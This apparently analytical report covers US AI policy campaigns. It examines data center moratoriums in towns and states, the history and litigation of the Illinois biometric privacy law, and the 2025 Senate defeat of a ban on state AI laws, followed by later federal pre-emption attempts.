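Forty out of 41 is a striking result, particularly as many of these places are small Ohio towns and not liberal strongholds. But the places weren't a random sample, because a question is most likely to reach the ballot where people already care about it. The results are therefore weaker evidence about towns that held no vote, though the polls suggest that opposition is common elsewhere too. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the votes to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years before most politicians took an interest.

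Among state governments, New York went furthest. In June, its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits as part of a package that also included protections for households. On July 14, without waiting for that bill to become law, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for one year. It was the country's first statewide moratorium. Some lawmakers think the order is too weak. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reports that a bill with stringent rules was on its way to Hochul in December, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

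Maine almost became the first state to enact a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. According to *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* in The Regulatory Review, her only objection was that the bill did not exempt one project that already had approval, and she said she would otherwise have signed it.

Residents can push even an officeholder who has favored data centers to restrict them, but the effect can wear off quickly, as it did in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had signed a 20-year tax break for data centers in 2015. In the summer of 2026, as rural communities protested and an election approached, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause,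 Report Finds* (Baddour 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that two advocacy groups found in the weeks that followed. Some applications had gone through an automated filing system, which the agency then shut down.

Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium of her own and predicted that he would lift his soon after the vote. The regulator had resumed issuing permits by November 16. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of the first went to a gas-fired power plant for a SpaceX data center. Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives when she takes office in January, but new laws would generally not take effect until September 2027.

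Most state legislators have moved more cautiously, and the biggest change is in what they propose. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compared 308 bills from the previous few years with 473 from the 2026 legislatures, including some in Congress. The share that would create or increase incentives for data centers fell from about 32% to 11%. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the drop is too large to be explained by a few doubtful classifications.

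Few of these bills have become law. By the end of July 2026, states had enacted 47, of which 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives and 12 ordered studies or data collection. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) describes state bills as "struggling to pass" while towns and councils were winning. Organizers have found it much easier to make tax breaks unpopular than to get statewide limits enacted.

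### How much building actually stopped

Estimates of how much local opposition has slowed data center construction differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, reviewed the moratoriums project by project in October. It concluded that more than 300 moratoriums would probably delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The affected areas had about 21 gigawatts planned, and SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Its analysis excluded the Texas pause.

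Both can be right because they measure different things. Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects, so its total includes some that may later go ahead. It also counts projects affected by any kind of opposition, such as a county board's refusal to rezone, which an audit of moratoriums would not cover. Both firms also have a commercial interest in the question. Data Center Watch's customers pay to learn about political risk, while SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of a building boom that moratoriums would interrupt. The SemiAnalysis audit is better evidence of what moratoriums do because it covers each site individually.

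It attributes this to moratoriums that often cover the wrong sites or permits, or come at the wrong time. A pause on new applications has little effect on a project that already has its permits. Tilton found that only a quarter of local restrictions were in rural areas, where developers plan to put two-thirds of new facilities. She suggests this is because cities have hosted data centers for longer, and because rural residents have a harder time organizing when they often have little local news and get little information from developers.

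Developers can also respond to local opposition by moving. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. In such cases the first town's residents win, but the data center still gets built, perhaps somewhere with weaker rules. For this reason, the institute argues for statewide, regional and federal pauses.

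Future data center construction is less secure. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, published by SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimate that about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. They expect another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which had not been started, and call a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the US buildout. After the election, Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers held about 45% of planned US capacity. The campaigns may therefore have a large effect through governors, even though local pauses have so far stopped little construction.

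Critics doubt that a pause is the right goal. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make projects transparent and work with the people affected. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a moratorium a "policy sledgehammer" that may leave the disputes over power and water unresolved. Organizers can fairly reply that most local moratoriums exist to give officials time to write rules. But Texas resumed permits before its grid operator had published the findings of the review that was supposed to justify the pause.

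### Rules on buildings and rules on models

The campaigns have mostly changed siting rules, which govern where a data center can go, how much power and water it can use and who pays for them. Rules on models instead cover what an AI developer must do before and after releasing a system, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. A county can reject a data center, but its residents can still use, and be harmed by, a model that runs in another state. A company could also meet every local demand about noise and electricity and still release an unsafe model.

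Organizers hope that rules on data centers will lead to rules on AI models, and there is some evidence for this. Bernard notes that opposition to AI itself motivates some of the people who fight data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill that would halt data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections, using local anger about data centers as leverage to regulate models. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so it's unclear how many of those voters wanted rules on models.

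AI safety has also become an election issue in some places. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leading candidates in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district ran on it. But that district is in Manhattan, and the result is not evidence of a link to the data center campaigns upstate.

The legislative record is the strongest evidence against a spillover. Bernard found that concern about AI as a product was "almost entirely absent" from the state data center bills, even though it motivates some activists. State legislators treated data centers as large industrial buildings. No data center bill in the current Congress has become law, including the one from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. In Texas, none of Hinojosa's demands concerns how AI models behave. They include union labor, an end to subsidies and non-disclosure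 agreements, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, and a say for communities over sites.

Organizers may find it hard to turn opposition to data centers into support for AI regulation. A neighbor worried about her electricity bill has no particular reason to care how a company tests its chatbot, and officials can meet her demand without regulating AI. The White House has already backed a voluntary pledge for data centers to cover their own power costs. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in Jacobin, a socialist magazine that might have been expected to support the moratoriums, calls blocking construction a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the real challenge is democratic oversight of how AI develops.

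Siting rules could still affect AI indirectly. Developers need computing power to train and run their models, so a long freeze on new data centers in several large states could slow them down or push construction abroad. Such a freeze would affect careful and careless developers alike.

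## Professional advocacy groups: the Illinois biometric privacy law

Residents who fight data centers have formed hundreds of local groups, and they have mostly won limits on where and when companies can build. People who favor professional advocacy point to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law that had no such movement behind it. It regulates how companies collect biometrics, which are body measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. Companies need written consent, and people whose data they take without it can sue. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) puts total settlements at billions of dollars. The Act became an AI law almost by accident, because facial recognition software uses face scans.

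The ACLU of Illinois, the national group's state affiliate, describes the law as "an initiative led by the ACLU of Illinois" in its 2024 briefing, *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. This claim rests mostly on the group's own word, since nobody mentioned the group in the floor debates on the bill. Some indirect support comes from an online harassment bill that the Senate passed on July 10, 2008, the day of the privacy bill's last vote. The House had added "language that the ACLU wanted" to that bill, as its sponsor explained in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2008). If the group could get that bill changed, it could plausibly have drafted the privacy bill.

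### From a payment pilot to a statute

Senator Terry Link introduced Senate Bill 2400 on February 14, 2008, in response to companies that let shoppers pay by fingerprint. The largest in Illinois was Pay By Touch, which had installed scanners across the state. The opening findings of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2400* (2008) name Pay By Touch as one of the systems that national corporations were testing at banks, grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. According to the findings, a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint.

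Pay By Touch entered bankruptcy in late 2007 and was still collapsing while legislators considered the bill. The House sponsor, Representative Kathy Ryg, told her colleagues in May that the company had stopped its service in March and that a California court had approved the sale of its database. She said customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were left wondering what would happen to their data, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House of Representatives Transcription Debate* (2008). The shutdown and the sale probably gave an existing bill more urgency. *Untag Me*, a law review article, presents the law as a response to the company's collapse. Link filed the bill after the bankruptcy began, but his draft doesn't mention any financial trouble, and the service didn't stop until a month later.

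According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008), the Senate passed the bill 58 to 0 on April 16, and the House passed an amended version 113 to 0 on May 30. The Senate accepted the House's changes 42 to 0 on July 10. The governor signed the bill on October 3, and it took effect the same day.

| Provision | Introduced, February 2008 | Enacted, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|
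| Who must comply | Companies and public agencies | Companies only, with exemptions for banks and government contractors |
| What the law protects | Any permanent physical characteristic that can identify a person | A fixed list: retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry |
| Medical data | No exemption | Patient data, donated organs and medical images exempt |
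| Consent | Informed written consent | Informed written consent, or a release that an employee signs as a condition of the job |
| Who can sue | Any person aggrieved by a violation | The same |
| Damages per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual losses if higher | The same |

Most of the changes narrowed the law. Legislators also deleted a definition that would have let people recover their lawyers' fees when a suit only led a company to change its practices. No amendment removed the right to sue or changed the amounts of damages.

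### How government agencies got out

The February bill held government to almost the same rules as companies. State agencies, local governments and school districts would have needed consent to collect fingerprints or face scans, except in criminal investigations. In March a Senate committee also exempted agencies that issue driver's licenses. The version the Senate passed in April, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2400*, delayed the rules for public agencies until 2011 and exempted eight kinds of government activity from the consent requirement, including arrests, prisons, probation and employee background checks.

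On May 28 the House Executive Committee removed public agencies from the bill altogether. Its amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* (2008), also exempted banks that federal privacy law already covered. Two days later the House added an exemption for contractors working for state or local government.

Link told the Senate in July that the bankers' association, the city of Chicago and the state's prison department had requested the House amendments, but he didn't say who had asked for what. The bank exemption suited the bankers, and the city and the prisons had the most to gain from removing public agencies from the bill's coverage. His only explanation was that the changes addressed some of their problems. In April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2008), he had said that he had addressed everyone's concerns and knew of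 no opposition. Either these objections came later or the April compromise had not satisfied the city and the prisons.

As a substitute, the House added a 27-member committee to study how government used biometrics, with four seats for the public, including civil liberties and electronic privacy advocates. The committee had to report before January 1, 2009, the day the clause creating it expired. The governor didn't sign the bill until October, which left less than three months for the committee, which also needed money that legislators had not yet provided. Ryg tried again in February 2009 with the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0742* (2009), which proposed a smaller committee and a December 2010 deadline. The Act still excludes government agencies, so it put no limit on police use of facial recognition, which the city bans addressed a decade later.

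If the ACLU wanted the February text, it lost all of the rules on government. That was a large concession for a civil liberties group, but it does not seem to have weakened the rest of the bill, because the rules on companies kept their enforcement clause.

### What gave the law its force

Before a company takes a fingerprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the print, why, and for how long, and then get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data. For an employer with a fingerprint time clock, getting consent can be as simple as adding one form to an employee's first-day paperwork.

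The private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach without waiting for a regulator, made this small duty expensive to ignore. A worker whose employer stores her fingerprint without permission usually can't prove that it harmed her, so an ordinary lawsuit would be worth very little. The Act sets fixed damages, which give her claim a value without that proof. The Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Lawyers can combine thousands of these claims in a class action, and the Act makes the losing company pay their fees.

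Until August 2024, under the Illinois Supreme Court's reading of the law, an employer that scanned an employee's fingerprint without her signed consent committed a separate violation with each scan. If she clocked in once a day, 250 days a year, that made 250 violations a year. An amendment that August limited her to one recovery, however often the employer scanned her finger.

| Time in the job | Scans | Most she could recover before the amendment | Most she could recover after it |
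|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless | $1,000 or $5,000 |
| One year | 250 | $250,000 or $1.25 million | $1,000 or $5,000 |
| Five years | 1,250 | $1.25 million or $6.25 million | $1,000 or $5,000 |

For 100 such employees over one year, the maximum at the lower rate fell from $25 million to $100,000. These are upper limits because the Act says that a winner "may recover" the sums, which leaves judges some discretion. The old figures would have doubled if employees had also clocked out by fingerprint. Sending the scans to an outside vendor without consent breaks a separate rule and could add to either total.

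### Quiet years, then 2,000 lawsuits

Little happened at first. The ACLU of Illinois' *SB 2400* (2008), a summary from the day of the signing, described the penalties for negligence as "minimal", which may have meant only that the law set a minimum. The first lawsuits to attract wide attention came in 2015, against Facebook and others. Even then, advocates worried that technology had changed so much since 2008 that the law might not be strong enough, as the ACLU of Illinois' *Facebook keeps getting sued over face recognition software* reports.

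In 2016, with suits pending against Facebook, a legislator filed a bill just before the Memorial Day weekend that would have removed face, iris, retina and hand scans from the Act. EFF expected it to pass quickly before the session ended. The next day it sent legislators a letter opposing the bill, co-signed by the ACLU of Illinois, Illinois PIRG, Consumer Watchdog and other groups, and the bill failed. The letter may not have stopped the bill, but groups without permanent staff would have struggled to respond so quickly. *Illinois act leading nation* (2017) noted that Illinois had become the site of litigation over the law.

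Biometric Update's *BIPA one step closer to seeing its first major change since* (2024) counts over 2,000 lawsuits under the law since 2018. Facebook paid the largest settlement, $650 million in 2020, or about $400 each for more than a million people in Illinois. A jury awarded $228 million in another case, but a judge vacated the verdict and the parties settled for $75 million, according to Blank Rome.

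The Facebook case also depended on how judges read the Act. The Act excludes photographs, and Facebook's software identified people from photographs that users had uploaded. Myers (2025), a law journal note, argues that courts have misread the plain text by treating data taken from photographs as biometric. The wording gives this argument some support, because the Act also excludes information "derived from" the excluded items. The usual answer is that the Act protects a scan of face geometry whatever the software scans. The Senate's April version listed "facial recognition", which suggests that legislators had it in mind, but the final text omits the phrase. Judges are therefore partly responsible for the law's effect on technology companies.

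Whether the suits improved anyone's privacy is disputed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook, argues that they mainly enriched lawyers. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, told The Record that the law also kept some products, such as certain doorbell cameras, out of Illinois. The best evidence that the suits did improve privacy is the ACLU's own case against Clearview AI, the face-search app. An Illinois court refused to halt the case in 2021, and a settlement the next year barred Clearview from giving most private businesses access to its database of faces, not only in Illinois but across the country.

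### White Castle and the 2024 amendment

The dispute over damages reached its height in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle. An employee who started in 2004 said that the company required her to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and didn't ask for her consent until 2018. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe as much as $17 billion, equivalent to 17 million scans at $1,000 each. The court acknowledged the danger of ruinous awards and "respectfully suggest[ed]" that the legislature clarify its intent.

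Businesses had wanted changes for years. Blank Rome counts dozens of failed attempts to amend the law over the previous decade. One was House Bill 559 in 2021, sponsored by Jim Durkin, the House Republican leader. Durkin had been on the House floor in 2008 when the chamber passed the original law with no votes against. Several Democrats joined Republicans in approving his bill 10 to 5 in committee, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois considers amending America's toughest biometric privacy law*, but it went no further.

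The White Castle ruling made the argument for these efforts much stronger. According to the ACLU, opponents of the law pushed to exempt whole industries, including data centers and trucking. Legislators instead worked out a narrower change with the state's retail merchants, the Chamber of Commerce, trial lawyers and the ACLU. It would limit damages to one recovery per person and leave the consent rules unchanged. Business groups attacked the first version of this proposal (Miller, 2023, *Dems' BIPA change assailed by business groups*), and no change became law that session.

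Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, brought the proposal back in 2024, and the Senate passed it 46 to 13 in April. Business groups were still divided over it, according to Capitol News Illinois. In a House committee, every Republican voted against it, according to Biometric Update's *Amendments to limit biometric data privacy damages advance in Illinois' House*. Republicans still did not support large damages, and John Curran, their Senate leader, called Illinois "a true outlier" and wanted further changes. Nine House Republicans joined the Democrats in the final vote of 81 to 30, according to Miller (2024), in *It's just a bill*. On August 2, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the amendment, which also allowed electronic signatures on consent forms.

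The amendment was a large win for business compared with the White Castle ruling, because it removed almost all of an employer's potential damages. It changed much less relative to the years before that ruling, when nobody knew how courts would count violations, and companies didn't get the exemptions they had asked for. The ACLU took no position, though it warned that weak enforcement is a bad way to protect fundamental rights.

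The right to sue also gave trial lawyers, a well-organized profession, a financial interest in the Act, so the ACLU no longer had to defend it alone. NetChoice sees this as a defect, but it helps explain why so many attempts to weaken the Act failed.

The amendment didn't state whether it covered lawsuits that people had already filed. In February 2025 Representative Jeff Keicher proposed the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2866* (2025), which would apply it to them. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838*, would waive some consent requirements for security purposes and exempt certain biometric time clocks and locks, which would exclude many of the employers that workers have sued. The House sent HB2838 back to its Rules Committee on March 27, 2026.

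### Texas and Washington without the right to sue

Texas and Washington also restrict the commercial use of biometrics. The Texas law has been in force in its present form since 2009, and Washington passed its law in 2017. In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty in Texas is $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed amount in Illinois.

Even so, Texas brought its first case under the law only in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. Washington's law has produced nothing on that scale.

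A state can therefore win a very large payment without private lawsuits. But allowing them means that enforcement doesn't depend on one official's priorities and reaches ordinary employers as well as famous companies. A Texas restaurant with a fingerprint clock had little reason to worry about the attorney general, while a similar restaurant in Illinois could be sued at any time. The Illinois settlement probably helped Texas too, since it had already shown that Facebook would pay.

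The ACLU still describes the Illinois law as the only one of its kind that lets individuals sue. This is true of laws devoted to biometrics, but a 2023 Washington health privacy law also lets people sue over some biometric data.

### Was anyone watching in 2008?

A rival explanation is that the bill passed because the companies it would hurt hadn't noticed it, in which case the ACLU deserves much less credit. Pay By Touch, the company the bill named, had collapsed, and Facebook hadn't yet started suggesting names for the faces in photos. At final passage, nobody in either chamber spoke against the bill or asked the sponsors a question.

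The unanimous votes are weak evidence for any view. Right after passing the biometrics bill 58 to 0, the Senate passed a bill on Asian carp in the Illinois River by the same vote. Sponsors of other bills that day also told the Senate they knew of no opposition.

The exemptions are more revealing, because they show that some interests were paying attention and got what they needed. Ryg listed hospitals, organ donation programs, licensed fingerprint vendors, government contractors and banks among those with exemptions. The April text also let employers make signing a release a condition of the job, so someone had thought about workplaces. But the floor debates contain no sign of restaurant chains, makers of time clocks or technology companies. They could have objected in private, but the damages clause stayed unchanged, and businesses like these later had to pay under it. This fits the rival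 reading well, since the interests that took part in 2008 mostly escaped the law, unlike those that stayed away.

Inattention can't fully explain the result, because technology companies and employers were presumably just as inattentive in other states, and no other state passed a law like this one. The ACLU most likely put the right to sue and fixed damages into the first draft, though no public document names the author. The Pay By Touch pilots gave the group a local example that advocates in most states lacked. Inattention also can't explain why the law survived from 2016 to 2023, when companies were watching closely and wanted it changed, though by then its defenders only had to block amendments.

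Advocates have found the result hard to repeat now that companies know what a private right of action can cost them. When Congress debated a national privacy bill that would have let individuals sue, NetChoice cited Illinois as a warning. The Record reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee in charge, was redrafting the bill and might scale back the right to sue.

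## Broad coalitions: the defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

Most of the businesses that the Illinois privacy law would later hurt paid no attention when it passed. Far more people paid attention in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump and the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee backed the ban, and some technology executives welcomed the idea. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

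People who credit coalitions with moving AI policy cite this vote as evidence. The ban was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which Republicans could pass without any Democratic votes. The ban's opponents controlled neither chamber, but they had an unusual range of allies, including Republican governors, Democratic senators, bereaved parents and privacy groups. Cohen and colleagues linked this kind of variety to success in California.

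### A ban inside a budget bill

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress often pre-empts state laws by replacing them with a national rule, but the 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting one. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws holds back American companies competing with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

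The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, by 215 to 214 in May. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional funds from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted this version.

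The two sides disagreed about how much money was at risk. The Covington lawyers refer only to additional funding, while the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* puts the amount at $42 billion. Either way, the rewrite gave governors a second reason to object, because a state that kept its AI laws could also lose money for internet access.

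### Who lined up against it

State officials made up the largest part of the opposition. Forty attorneys general objected, as did more than 260 state legislators, who called the measure "reckless" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Seventeen Republican governors, more than half of the party's total, sent Congress their own letter. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led them.

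Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She called the ban "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Nashville's country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent, and the ban threatened laws of that kind.

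The coalition also ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Industry was split. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued that a ten-year ban was too long given how fast AI is changing, and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, did much of the coordinating inside the Senate. On June 18 she held an online roundtable with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and the attorneys general of both their states. On June 27 and 28 her office released statements and letters from hundreds of organizations and elected officials.

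### A deal that lasted less than a day

Blackburn had opposed the ban from the beginning and had worked for years on children's online safety. On the last weekend in June, Cruz offered her a compromise that would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. The ban would still be tied to broadband money.

Critics pointed out that, despite the exemptions, states still couldn't enforce an AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could therefore have argued in court that even a child safety law was too burdensome. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the wording would invite a flood of lawsuits and create a different kind of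 patchwork. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey had already introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision, and on the night of June 30 Blackburn joined her in backing the same text. The Senate adopted it at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

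Senators Blackburn and Cruz explained the collapse differently. Blackburn cited "problems with the language" and told the Senate that states had passed online protections while Congress had repeatedly failed to. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He said "outside interests opposed that deal", including China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the ban.

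### Who made the difference

Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate, so opponents of the ban needed four of them and all 47 senators on the Democratic side for a majority of 51. Andrews counts exactly four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had spoken out against the ban from the start. If she had kept to the deal and no other senator had changed sides, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 tie. But Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, and if she was not one of the four, the opponents could have won without Blackburn.

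People on both sides thought the ban had come close to passing. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote it had still looked as if it might survive. Both men had reasons to tell it this way, Cruz to blame one colleague and Steyer to make the victory dramatic, but they had opposite interests and gave similar accounts.

The interests of Tennessee's musicians explain much of what Blackburn bargained for, but less of why she withdrew from the compromise, which was written partly to protect the ELVIS Act. They could explain her withdrawal only if she came to believe that the compromise didn't really protect the act. The "burden" clause gave her grounds to believe this, and that explanation fits the reason she gave.

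This clause gives advocacy groups their best claim to have influenced the outcome. The letters from governors, attorneys general and legislators had all gone out before the weekend, and Blackburn still made a deal. Criticism of the wording began only once the terms were known, and much of it came from lawyers at advocacy groups and from Cantwell's staff. The sequence suggests that this criticism changed her mind, although only something like a message from her office could confirm it. Republican officials at home may also have called her that Monday.

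State officials still have the strongest claim to have made the ban's defeat possible. The ban would have taken away their own powers, so many governors and attorneys general would probably have objected even without the advocacy groups. Without the governors, Republican senators would have faced mostly liberal opponents, which is how Cruz tried to describe the coalition. The coalition therefore owed less to organizing than it seemed to, because its most useful members were officeholders defending their own authority.

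The House might also have stopped the ban if the Senate had kept it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill in May, said she would not vote for the final version if it included the AI provision. The final bill, without the ban, passed the House by 218 to 214. If Greene had switched her vote, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215, but a second switch would have produced a tie and defeated it. Leaders could, however, have persuaded such members to vote for the bill anyway.

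The senators agreed less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. By the time they voted, Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and the ban was going to fail. Senators who had supported it had little to gain from voting for a doomed proposal that most Republican governors opposed, and their leaders needed to finish the tax bill after a 27-hour voting session. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the budget bill as a whole. A vote the day before, with the compromise intact, would probably have been close to even.

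The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban also did not agree that states should keep their powers for good. Cantwell said the result would let the Senate work on a national framework. Steyer complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level", which suggests he might accept a ban in exchange for a good enough federal law. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee in charge, said he would keep working for pre-emption.

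### The attempts that followed

Supporters of pre-emption have tried at least eight more times, through Congress, the president, a federal agency and one AI company's draft.

| Date | Vehicle | Effect on state laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Annual defense bill | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits against state laws; loss of some broadband money | In force, with no court ruling |
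| March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress for one "minimally burdensome" standard | Not law |
| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft | Three-year override of laws on developing AI models | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats conflicting state laws as already overridden | Proposal only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties for developers on three subjects | Sponsors are rewriting it |
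| September 2026 | Senate talks | Override of state AI laws | Stalled before the election |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Override of some laws on the same three subjects | Company promised to rewrite the wording |

The defense bill repeated the 2025 approach. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in November that Republican leaders were seeking support for a new ban, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". The earlier opponents objected again, but their pressure may not have been the main reason the ban failed. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, noted that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker had done little to promote it. He also said that technology companies were spending more on lobbying than before. Some were also putting money into elections,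 as a later section describes.

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has raised this objection to each federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

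The order may have had some effect anyway. Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Legal pressure probably encouraged the change, but Colorado had already amended the law once and might have weakened it without being sued. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that spring, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

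### What Congress would have to offer

An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans who wanted pre-emption outside the budget process needed Democratic votes. Representative Jay Obernolte of California spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

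Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came out on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have "federalized" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most capable models, according to a Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

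The offer split the coalition that had beaten the 2025 ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group, rejected the draft completely. Its AI policy counsel called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the pre-emption. In 2025 these groups only had to oppose a ban, but once a federal law was on offer, they disagreed about how much protection would make up for the loss of state powers.

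Opposition still moved the bill closer to what critics wanted. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower version that covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still enforce general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. According to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption during seven weeks of feedback on the draft. Nat Purser, who had voiced concerns about the June draft, praised the change in another release there.

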